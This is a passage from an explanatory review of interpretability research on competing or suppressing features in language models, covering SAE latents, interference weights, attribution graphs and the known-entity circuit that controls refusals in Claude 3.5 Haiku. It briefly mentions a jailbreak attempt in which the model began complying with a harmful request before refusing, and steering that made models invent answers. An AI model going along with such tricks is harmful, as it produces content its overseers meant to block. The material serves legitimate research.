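Other pairs could look like rivals just by chance. Among 44,850 pairs of unrelated, frequently active latents, the 20 most negative correlations over 200 questions would typically lie between about −0.23 and −0.29. The study doesn't report checking whether its chosen pairs remained negatively correlated on new questions.

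Even with better controls, a change in output wouldn't show that the latents suppress each other, and the study didn't measure latent B in later layers after steering. It also counted any change in the output, even if the new answer was unrelated to either latent.

### Does rivalry predict wrong answers?

In the third experiment, Harshavardhan gave each question a rivalry score and used it to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A correlation can't be calculated from one question, so he based the score on the decoder directions of the 50 most active latents at layer 10. The score is the 5th percentile of the cosines between all 1,225 pairs of these directions. The model was wrong more often on questions with more negative scores.

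The study used AUROC to measure how well each score predicted whether an answer was correct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rivalry score reached 0.689, while softmax confidence, the probability the model assigns to its top next token, reached 0.808.

An AUROC of 0.689 on 400 questions is well above chance, so the score contains some information about correctness. Unlike the first experiment, though, it measures overlap between latents that are active together, which is one part of effective interference. Two latents that never activate together can't both be among the 50 most active on a question, so the strongest rivals in the first experiment would contribute nothing to the score as a pair. Harshavardhan acknowledges that the score is only a proxy for rivalry.

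The study excluded questions with entropies between 0.5 and 0.7, which may also have raised the AUROC. Suppose the model answers 40% of the low-entropy questions and 10% of the high-entropy questions correctly. A score that only separates the two groups would have an AUROC of 0.70, even though it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. The figure for softmax confidence has the same problem. Calculating the AUROC within each group, or on randomly chosen questions, would show how much of the prediction depends on this selection.

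Neither the rivalry score nor softmax confidence requires repeated answers, which Harshavardhan presents as an advantage of the rivalry score, but softmax confidence predicted correctness better. The rivalry score could still be useful if it detected errors that softmax confidence missed, but the study doesn't report combining the two.

Nobody appears to have replicated any of the three experiments. The study's stated limitations include its use of only one model and one dataset.

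### Uncertain is not the same as wrong

The model probably also gets high-entropy questions wrong more often, so a difference between the groups could reflect either uncertainty or error. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and measured the entropy of each model's probabilities for the four answers. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the rest.

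To find latents related to uncertainty, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and compared those it was uncertain about with those it was confident about. To find latents related to errors, they compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones. A latent could be more active when the model was uncertain, when it was wrong, or in both cases, and they called the last kind confounded. They then set latents to zero at the final token to see how this changed the model's answers.

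| Latents | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of setting them to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | One latent alone lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Errors only | 255 | 3,778 | Average accuracy changed by 0.03 points or less |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | A selected subset raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

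Removing the selected confounded latents also lowered the average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 in Llama and from 0.53 to 0.28 in Gemma. The researchers had chosen latents whose removal reduced entropy without lowering accuracy, but they tested removing them together on about 7,000 new questions. Removing random latents that passed the same selection barely changed the entropy, so the selection alone doesn't explain the effect.

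The models therefore became much more confident but hardly more accurate. In another test on Llama, Patel and colleagues selected confounded latents only to lower entropy. Setting these to zero reduced entropy about as much as before but lowered accuracy by almost 11 points, so an intervention that makes a model less uncertain can also make its answers worse.

The evidence for the three categories is weaker than the evidence for the effects on entropy. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of latents at $p < 0.05$ without correcting for the number of tests, so some latents must have passed by chance. This could explain part of the result for the error latents, which did almost nothing when set to zero and predicted correctness little better than chance. Only 7.5% of Llama's error latents stayed in the same category when the researchers divided the questions at the median entropy instead,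 though most of the others moved to the confounded category. The label "uncertainty only" means just that a latent passed one test and failed the other, so the latent could still respond to a question's difficulty or subject.

These results nevertheless offer an explanation other than rivalry, since individual latents can increase a model's uncertainty without competing in pairs. A negative correlation between two latents can also track uncertainty without any competition, as in the opposite pair that Sun and colleagues found at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B.

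The layers don't match either. Patel and colleagues found negligible differences in the first third of both models and the largest in the last third, while the rivalry study's most significant result is at layer 0. This is another reason to doubt that the layer 0 result reflects uncertainty about the answer, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two studies used different models, questions and measures.

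A few latents predicted whether the model would answer correctly almost as well as its output did. In Llama, three confounded latents at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for the entropy of the answer probabilities. The latents are also available earlier, a little over halfway through the model's 32 layers. When a classifier based on them selected the 53% of questions the model was most likely to get right, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Giving the model an "I don't know" option worked less well, with 64% accuracy on the 91% of questions it answered, compared with 66% when the classifier selected 90%. These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with the rivalry study's because the questions and models are different.

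### Can correlations predict the effect of an intervention?

The rivalry study uses correlations to choose latents and then steers them, on the assumption that steering tests the same relationship. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why a correlation may not match the effect of steering. Suppose the first two numbers in an activation vector are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. The output is perfectly correlated with the first number, but changing that number alone has no effect.

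Their general result is that two models can produce identical data on every natural input and still respond differently to an intervention. This can happen whenever the intervention moves the activations in a direction that the natural inputs don't cover. No correlation, significance test or classifier based only on those inputs can then determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect.

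Researchers with access to the model can instead calculate the effect of a small change from its gradient. If $F(x)$ is the output and $\Delta(x)$ is the change to the activation vector, the average effect is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)]$$

Guo and colleagues tested this in four language models, including Gemma 2 2B, on 11 kinds of task. For latents chosen by a statistical measure of importance, the gradient's estimate was typically 3% to 5% as large as the effect implied by a regression on the latent's activity. The researchers also steered the models by small amounts using latents chosen by the size of their regression coefficients, and the gradient's estimates matched the measured effects almost exactly.

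When researchers set single latents to zero and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used only the final token. If a latent fired only on earlier tokens, the regression predicted no change, which counted as wrong. But the gradient's estimates became unreliable for most latents when the steering was five times the latent's highest observed activation.

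Guo and colleagues studied correlations between latents and outputs, not between pairs of latents, but their argument also applies if $F(x)$ is the score of a latent in a later layer. Two rival latents with a correlation of −0.5 could therefore raise each other, lower each other or have no effect on each other. Guo and colleagues also found that pooling different answers and prompt lengths can produce most of an apparent relationship. Mixing several kinds of question in the rivalry study creates a similar problem.

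### How could one test suppression directly?

A direct test has to compare an earlier layer with a later one. For example, it could use latent A at layer 10 and a latent B at layer 14 that tracks the rival concept. Researchers would run the model twice on the same question, once normally and once after subtracting A's contribution, $z_A d_A$, from the activation vector, and measure the change in B's score, $\Delta p_B$. The score is more useful than B's activation because it can rise even if B remains off.

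Overlap alone changes B's score by $-z_A(w_B \cdot d_A)$. The change caused by the layers in between is therefore

$$\Delta p_B + z_A\,(w_B \cdot d_A)$$

Suppose A has an activation of 5 and $w_B \cdot d_A = -0.2$. Removing A raises B's score by 1 through overlap alone. If the measured rise is 1.6, the layers in between were lowering B's score by 0.6 when A was present. If the rise is 1, there is no sign that those layers inhibit B.

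Researchers should choose the rival pairs using one set of questions and test them on another. They should compare questions of the same kind and leave out pairs whose directions are nearly opposite. As a control, they could remove latents that aren't rivals of B but are as active as A and overlap with B as much as A does. A linear classifier for B's concept would help rule out absorption.

To test whether suppression is connected with uncertainty, researchers would repeat the test on high-entropy and low-entropy questions, and look separately at the questions the model answers correctly. If the rivalry hypothesis is right, removing latent A should raise latent B more on high-entropy questions than on low-entropy ones, after subtracting the effect of overlap.

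If the two latents favour different answers, researchers could also check whether removing A raises the logit of B's answer, which is the model's score for that answer before it converts scores into probabilities. They should measure the logit rather than the probability because probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the logit of A's answer makes B's answer more likely even if A never inhibited B.

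## Can suppression be read from the model's weights?

To test for suppression with interventions, researchers have to choose a pair of latents and run the model on many inputs. A model's weights are the same for every input, so if researchers could read from the weights which latents inhibit which, they could find every such pair without running the model.

### Virtual weights

No weight in a language model directly connects two latents, but one can calculate a virtual weight between them. Through the residual stream alone, the virtual weight from latent A to a later latent B is the familiar product $w_B \cdot d_A$, the amount that each unit of A's activation adds to B's score. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also include the routes through attention heads, which carry A's output to other tokens. If $M_r$ is the matrix that a route $r$ applies, and the identity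 matrix for the residual stream, the full virtual weight is

$$v_{A \to B} = w_B \cdot \Big(\sum_r M_r\Big)\, d_A$$

and A contributes $z_A\, v_{A \to B}$ to B's score. The attention routes depend on how much attention each head pays to each token, so only the part that goes straight through the residual stream is the same for every input. Even that part is only approximate in most models, because they rescale the activation vector before each layer.

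For SAE latents in two different layers, $w_B \cdot d_A$ is only the overlap that a test of suppression has to subtract. This product is more informative for transcoders, where a negative virtual weight means an MLP's output lowers B's score. That may be inhibition, but it can also happen by accident.

### Negative weights without inhibition

Suppose a model needs only three connections between an early layer and a later one. A latent for French text should activate a latent for French vocabulary, one for Python code should activate one for Python keywords, and one for sports reports should activate one for match scores. The virtual weights for these three pairs should be 1, and those for the other six pairs should be 0.

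If the residual stream has only two dimensions, no choice of directions can achieve this. The table of virtual weights is the product of a 3-by-2 matrix and a 2-by-3 matrix, so its rank is at most 2, while the ideal table has rank 3. Arranging the three directions at 120 degrees to one another, as in the earlier triangle, gives these weights instead:

| | French vocabulary | Python keywords | Match scores |
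|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Python code | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Sports report | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Six of the nine weights are negative, although no latent needs to inhibit another. On an English sports report, the sports latent might have an activation of 4, which lowers the French vocabulary latent's score from 0 to −2. This changes nothing, because the French vocabulary latent would have been off anyway. On a French sports report where both early latents have an activation of 1, the same weight is harmful because it lowers the French vocabulary score from 1 to 1/2.

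### A toy model of interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. To demonstrate them, the three Anthropic researchers used Elhage and colleagues' toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and with each feature active 2% of the time. They treat the network as 100 tiny circuits, each of which copies one feature from the input to the output. If $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and $a$ is the list of feature strengths, the network computes

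$$\hat{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ua + b), \qquad U = W^\top W$$

The entries of $U$ are the virtual weights. With enough dimensions, $U$ would be the identity matrix, so the 9,900 weights between different features, called interference weights, are by-products of compression. When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, the weights that copied features were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

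The useful weights stood out by their size in that network, but they don't always. A second network had to learn a random set of connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. As in the copying network, the connections to be learned were all positive, so neither experiment contained useful inhibition to compare with negative interference.

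In a third experiment, the data had two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative, though the task did not require one set to inhibit the other. The negative weights fit Elhage and colleagues' finding that features that do not occur together tend to get opposed directions. If two features exclude each other and have a strongly negative weight between them, a researcher might wrongly count the weight as independent evidence of suppression.

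Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have in a network with enough room. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. If a useful connection has a weight of 0.7 but would have a weight of 1 with enough room, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is useful under the second.

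Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply. A dictionary with 10 million latents has about $10^{14}$ pairs, and the second definition requires a separate test for each. Olah and colleagues say that this problem is mainly why they developed attribution graphs, which trace the contributions of latents on a single prompt. An inactive latent contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights, so most interference weights do not appear in the graph.

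They describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in its claims. They also point out that interference weights really are part of the model, so a negative one lowers the second latent's score when both latents are active. Such weights may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail.

Virtual weights are easier to interpret within a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues looked at latents that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems and found that most of the connections between them made sense. For example, latents for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 had positive weights to latents for answers that end in 5. Outside such tasks, they found most virtual weights hard to understand.

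### Interference in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a language model small enough for them to calculate every virtual weight. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents on its MLP. Because the model doesn't rescale its activation vectors, the virtual weights and the transcoder's error together reproduce its output exactly.

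There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times as many as the model has parameters. Some connect tokens and positions to latents and output logits, either directly or through attention. Others connect latents to logits or determine how strongly one token attends to another. Because the model has only one MLP layer, no virtual weights connect one latent to another. The study can therefore show how tokens inhibit latents and how latents inhibit output tokens, but not whether latents inhibit each other.

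The model's largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. In one training text, for example, "IN" is followed by "E", as part of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

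### How the study measures effectiveness

The effectiveness of a weight is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Turner and colleagues express this change as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats, the same unit as the model's loss. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

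$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the activation of the source, which is 1 for a token that is present, and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. The formula explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. If the model already gives "utions" almost no probability after "IN", the weight between them has an effectiveness close to zero. This weight was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

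The calculation is different for weights that lead to a latent. A simple estimate based on small changes would give zero whenever the latent is off, so it would miss any weight that keeps the latent off. Turner and colleagues instead remove the weight's contribution from the latent's score and apply the threshold again. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 4 and receives 5 from attention and −3 from the current token. Its score is 2, so it is off. Without the negative weight, its score would be 5 and it would turn on, so the weight changes its activation by −5.

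Even this method can miss inhibition, because it removes one weight at a time. If two sources each contributed −3, the score would be −1, and removing either one would raise it only to 2. Each weight would appear to have no effect, although together they keep the latent off.

### How the study measures helpfulness

Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight improves the predictions. Helpfulness does, because it is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

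$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that is token $j$ and 0 otherwise.

A negative weight is useful when the rest of the model would otherwise overestimate the probability of the token it suppresses. Suppose a weight lowers token $j$'s logit by 1, leaving the token with a probability of 10%. Without the weight, the probability would be 23%. Removing the weight increases the loss by 0.16 if another token comes next and lowers it by 0.84 if token $j$ does. The weight is therefore helpful if token $j$ comes next less than 16% of the time in such contexts, and harmful if it does so more often.

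Training can't adjust each virtual weight separately, which could explain why some that lead to logits are harmful. The model's 331 million virtual weights are computed from 2.9 million parameters, and changing one parameter changes many virtual weights. If training could adjust each one separately, none that leads to a logit would end up harmful, because the loss is a convex function of each such weight and can't be higher at the best value than at zero. Incomplete training could also explain some of the harmful weights, since the model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

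### How much was interference?

Calculating helpfulness takes a lot of compute, so Turner and colleagues measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The harmful weights' combined effect on the loss was about a thirteenth of that of the helpful ones.

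These percentages cover weights of all sizes. The researchers don't give a separate figure for large weights, but they found helpful and harmful weights across the full range. For a latent that fires on the ends of French words, the largest weights promoted tokens in Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. For a latent that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights lowered the logits of tokens in Latin script, such as "European", which also made sense.

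Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include more of the extremes, the most effective weights were all helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness, so a high ranking alone doesn't prove that a weight is useful.

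Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, far too many for anyone to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of dividing the model into components would help more than a better filter.

### Did positive and negative weights differ?

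Positive weights had a total effectiveness of 3.62 and negative weights 1.59, so positive weights accounted for about 70% of the total. This suggests that excitation had more effect than inhibition in this model, but the measure may favour positive weights. The formula for weights that lead to a logit uses the token's probability after the weight has acted. For example, if a negative weight lowers a logit by 5 and reduces the token's probability from 50% to 0.7%, the formula gives it an effectiveness of 0.08 nats, although the true KL divergence is at least 0.65. If a positive weight raises the probability from 0.7% to 50%, the formula gives it 3.1 nats, although the true value is at most 1.8.

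The difference disappears when contributions are small, as most are, so it is unclear how much of the gap it explains. In the removal experiment, removing the least effective weights first usually harmed the model much less than removing the smallest first, but not for negative weights from latents to logits. The difference might also explain this exception, because the formula can underestimate this kind of inhibition.

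The clearest case of useful inhibition involved a latent that fires on line breaks in lists of declarations in code. Positions in the text made a nearly constant total contribution to this latent. They had its largest positive weights, which seemed to suggest that it tracked position, but they also had almost equal and opposite effects through attention. The line-break token itself had only a weak positive weight.

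In code, attention raised the latent's score by similar amounts on line breaks and on other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then lowered the score on those tokens, so the latent usually fired only on line breaks. These weights were among the most effective and helpful of the latent's direct weights. The model therefore uses inhibition, at least from tokens to latents, but recognising it in this case required measurements on real text.

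### Competition for attention

Latents can also compete for attention without any negative weight between them. In an attention head, each token forms a query and compares it with the keys of the tokens before it. A softmax turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, so attention to one token comes at the expense of the others. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate which latents would win this competition from the weights alone. If $q_i$ is the query that a head in the next layer forms from latent $i$'s decoder direction, $k_j$ is the key it forms from latent $j$'s, and $m_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head, the score is

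$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m_h}}$$

They then apply the softmax across every latent in the dictionary, as if latent $i$ had to divide its attention among all of them.

A negative score here doesn't imply suppression, because attention shares depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −1, −2 and −3. If the third score rises from 0 to 2, the first latent's share falls from 67% to 42%, although its own score hasn't changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores were negative in nearly every layer, but Liu and Deng note that this needn't mean the latents suppress one another.

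They classify a latent as a query specialist if it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten latents in at least one head. On average across layers, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. A latent is a key hub if the ten latents that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Key hubs made up 6% of latents in Gemma 2 9B and fewer than 1% in Llama.

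To test these labels, they removed individual latents from the activations on real text and measured how the head's attention changed. As a control, they removed another latent of similar decoder length that was active on the same token. Removing a query specialist had a larger effect than removing its control in at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested. For key hubs, the figure was at least 88%. The weights can therefore identify latents that influence attention. But the comparison for key hubs used the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't show how often the hub drew attention towards its token.

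Liu and Deng acknowledge that the simulated competition is stricter than the real one, because only a few hundred latents might be active on a real input. If one latent had a score of 8 and all the others had 0, it would get 91% of the attention among 300 latents, but only 15% in Gemma's dictionary of 16,384 and 8% in Llama's dictionary of 32,768. A latent that loses in the simulation may therefore win on real text. The larger dictionary may also be one reason Llama had fewer specialists.

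The simulation also differs from real attention in another way, which follows from their formula for the latter. The model's softmax compares tokens, and the scores of all the latents active on a token are added together before it applies. Two latents on the same token therefore contribute to a single score and don't compete for attention. Latents compete only if they are active on different tokens, and the outcome also depends on how active they are, which the simulation leaves out.

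### What does a negative weight justify saying?

A negative virtual weight from A to B means that A lowers B's score along that route whenever A is active, provided that attention and rescaling stay fixed. A's overall effect on B can still be positive. For example, if each unit of A's activation lowers B's score by 0.3 directly but also activates a third latent that raises B's score by 0.5, the net effect is an increase of 0.2.

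A negative weight also doesn't show that A ever affects whether B is active. Turner and colleagues note that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect latents that were never active together across millions of tokens. If A always keeps B off, the two are never active together, so Ameisen and colleagues warn that discarding such weights as interference would also discard the strongest cases of inhibition.

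One can distinguish these cases by calculating what B's score would have been without A's contribution. Suppose A has an activation of 5 and the virtual weight is −0.6, so A lowers B's score by 3, and B has a threshold of 1.5. If B's score is −1, removing A would raise it to 2, and B would become active. If B's score is −6, removing A would raise it only to −3, and B would stay off. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar search for inactive latents that would become active if a single other latent were removed.

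If A keeps B off on real inputs, we can say that A suppresses B on those inputs. This may not be useful to the model, since A could be keeping B off only because their directions overlap. To find out, one has to remove the connection and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

A could also suppress B when the virtual weight from A to B is positive or zero. A could activate another latent that inhibits B, or change which tokens an attention head attends to so that B no longer receives the information that would activate it. The virtual weight includes neither effect.

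## Does one feature suppress another in the model's own computation?

One feature suppresses another in at least one well-studied case. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, latents for familiar names reduce the activity of latents that would otherwise make the model decline to answer. The evidence comes from interventions. If one latent inhibits another, removing the first should make the second more active, and strengthening the first should make the second less active.

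### What does a negative edge mean?

Researchers can use an attribution graph to find promising pairs of latents on a single prompt. The graph's nodes include the latents that are active on the prompt, and its edges show how much each latent raises or lowers another. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

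They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million latents. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, but each latent here can add to the MLP output in its own layer and every later layer. Error nodes in the graph make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's. Attention patterns come from the original model and stay fixed.

A latent's score is then a sum of separate contributions:

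$$p_B = b_B + \sum_A z_A\, v_{A \to B} + e_B$$

The edge from A to B is $z_A\, v_{A \to B}$, which is A's activation times the virtual weight. The last term, $e_B$, is the direct contribution from the input tokens and error nodes. An edge of −5 means B's score would be 5 higher without A's direct contribution, if everything else stayed the same.

If feature A keeps feature B off, a graph traced back from the model's answer leaves out both B and the inhibitory edge from A to B. To find the inhibition, researchers have to trace back from B itself.

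Marks and colleagues (2025) built signed circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using gradients to estimate the effects. A negative edge in such a circuit is only a prediction about the original model until an intervention confirms it.

### How a familiar name prevents a refusal

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked about the same unfamiliar person in a chat, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of him. Developers fine-tune chat models to avoid guessing like this, so the researchers looked for the circuit that prevents it.

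The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" latents. They had positive edges from latents that fire on chats in general, which suggests they are on by default. Latents for unfamiliar names, which also seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared, raised the "can't answer" latents further. Other latents promoted the name of a sport but had less influence on the output.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the can't-answer latents were off or weaker. Latents related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" latents, and these inhibited the can't-answer latents. The researchers tested this circuit by changing groups of latents in the original model:

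| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declined to name one | Raised the known-answer and known-entity latents | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Lowered the known-answer latents | Sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
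| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Raised the unfamiliar-name latents | Still did not refuse |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declined to name one | Raised the known-answer latents | Invented an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Named a paper he did not write | Lowered the known-answer and known-entity latents | Declined, once the change was large enough |

Batson is one of the study's authors, and Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher. The Karpathy case suggests how this circuit can fail without intervention. His name activated several of the known-answer and known-entity latents, though more weakly than Jordan's did. These lowered the activity of the can't-answer latents even though the model lacked the answer, so it guessed a famous paper in his field.

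The interventions are good evidence of inhibition because they worked in both directions. Raising the known-answer latents on the Batson question lowered the can't-answer and unfamiliar-name latents, and larger increases lowered them more. Lowering the known-answer latents on the Karpathy question had the opposite effect.

Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, though. For each intervention, the researchers chose a layer and held the activations before it at fixed, changed values. Latents before that layer must respond as the graph's direct edges predict, so a drop in a can't-answer latent there isn't evidence that the graph is right. Only later latents and the model's answer can differ from the graph's predictions, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the answers as the most important check.

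The answers changed roughly as predicted, but the interventions had to be strong compared with the latents' normal activations. Raising the unfamiliar-name latents also did not make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

They don't describe a matched random control for these interventions. A random disturbance might stop the model from apologising, but it would be unlikely to produce a sport in one case and a refusal in another. The known-answer latents might also promote guessing without acting through the can't-answer latents, which is harder to rule out. One could test this by raising the known-answer latents while holding the can't-answer latents at their original values. If the model still named a sport, inhibition wouldn't be the whole explanation.

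### The same signal in sparse autoencoders

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had already found related latents with SAEs. Using questions about films, cities, sports players and songs, they identified directions that distinguish entities the model recognises from those it doesn't. Steering with these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

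The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning may therefore have connected refusal to a signal that the base model already had. This fits the Claude results, where the model guessed a sport in plain text but declined to guess in a chat.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the directions disrupt later attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question. This could suppress a "basketball" latent by keeping the relevant information from reaching it. An attribution graph with fixed attention can't show this effect.

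### Latents that suppress words

Other latents seem to suppress output words rather than later latents. In the last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found latents that activate just before a particular token and strongly lower its logit. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of these latents lowered the logit of "Austin", the correct answer, while other latents raised it. The researchers suspect that such latents keep the model from becoming too confident, but they aren't sure why there are so many or why they appear only in late layers.

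Researchers had seen similar effects in larger components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a predicted token if that token has already appeared in the text. This stops the model from copying earlier words too readily.

Latents that promote the same kind of behaviour can also promote different words. In one attempt to trick Claude into answering a harmful request, the model began to comply and then refused in a new sentence that started with "However". Some refusal latents had negative edges to "However" and instead promoted "I", the usual first word of a refusal. They therefore competed with other latents that also promoted refusal, but in a different wording.

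### Rivals that don't need to inhibit each other

A changed answer after an intervention isn't enough to show that one feature inhibits another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" latents, it ended the line with "habit".

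The same happened with a medical question. The model had latents active for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, and for disorders of the bile system. It suggested asking about visual disturbances, a symptom of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia latents, its most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which is common in bile disorders.

In both cases, the alternative was already active and could have determined the output simply because the competing latents were removed. The "rabbit" latents didn't need to lower the activity of the "habit" latents to have this effect. The known-entity case is stronger evidence of suppression because the researchers also measured changes in the latents that the intervention was supposed to inhibit.

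### How many concepts fit in a workspace?

The competitors so far have been individual latents or small groups of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ask whether concepts also compete for a limited shared space. They take the idea from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share a small workspace that information must compete to enter.

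They don't use SAE latents to find the workspace. Instead, they look for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. If $x_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they calculate how a small change to it affects the final layer's vector at that token and every later one, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

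$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The direction of word $w$ at layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to calculate the word's logit. This direction is called a J-lens vector. The method covers only words that are single tokens.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, a typical activation vector contained about 25 of these word directions. To get this figure, the researchers added directions to a reconstruction until another one helped no more than a random direction would. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions could explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside this workspace.

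Several of the 25 highest-ranked words can relate to the same idea. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the highest-ranked words included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To estimate how many unrelated concepts fit in the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and, at each comma, counted the listed words that ranked in the top 25 in any workspace layer.

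When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and this number didn't grow as the list continued. Only one or two were present within a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model therefore seemed to represent the category rather than remember the individual words.

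### Does a new concept displace an old one?

When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared from the top-ranked words after a single colour. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category likewise disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Words from the current category stayed among the top-ranked words long after they appeared in the list, so the change of category mattered more than how long ago a word appeared.

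This is displacement in the sense that a new topic replaces an old one in the readout, but it isn't evidence that colour features inhibit animal features. Each comma has its own activation vector, so the model doesn't have to erase information about animals from an earlier one. At the new comma, attention may simply bring in more information about colours.

The measure also creates some competition itself, because it counts only the top 25 words at each layer. An animal word can drop out when colour words overtake it, even if its own score hasn't changed. TopK SAEs have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found the same general pattern when they varied the cutoff to estimate how many list words were present, but comparing the words' scores before and after the switch would test displacement more directly.

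In another experiment, the model had to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. When these were two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance. At tokens where one was in the top 10, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that measured the second concept on a separate prompt.

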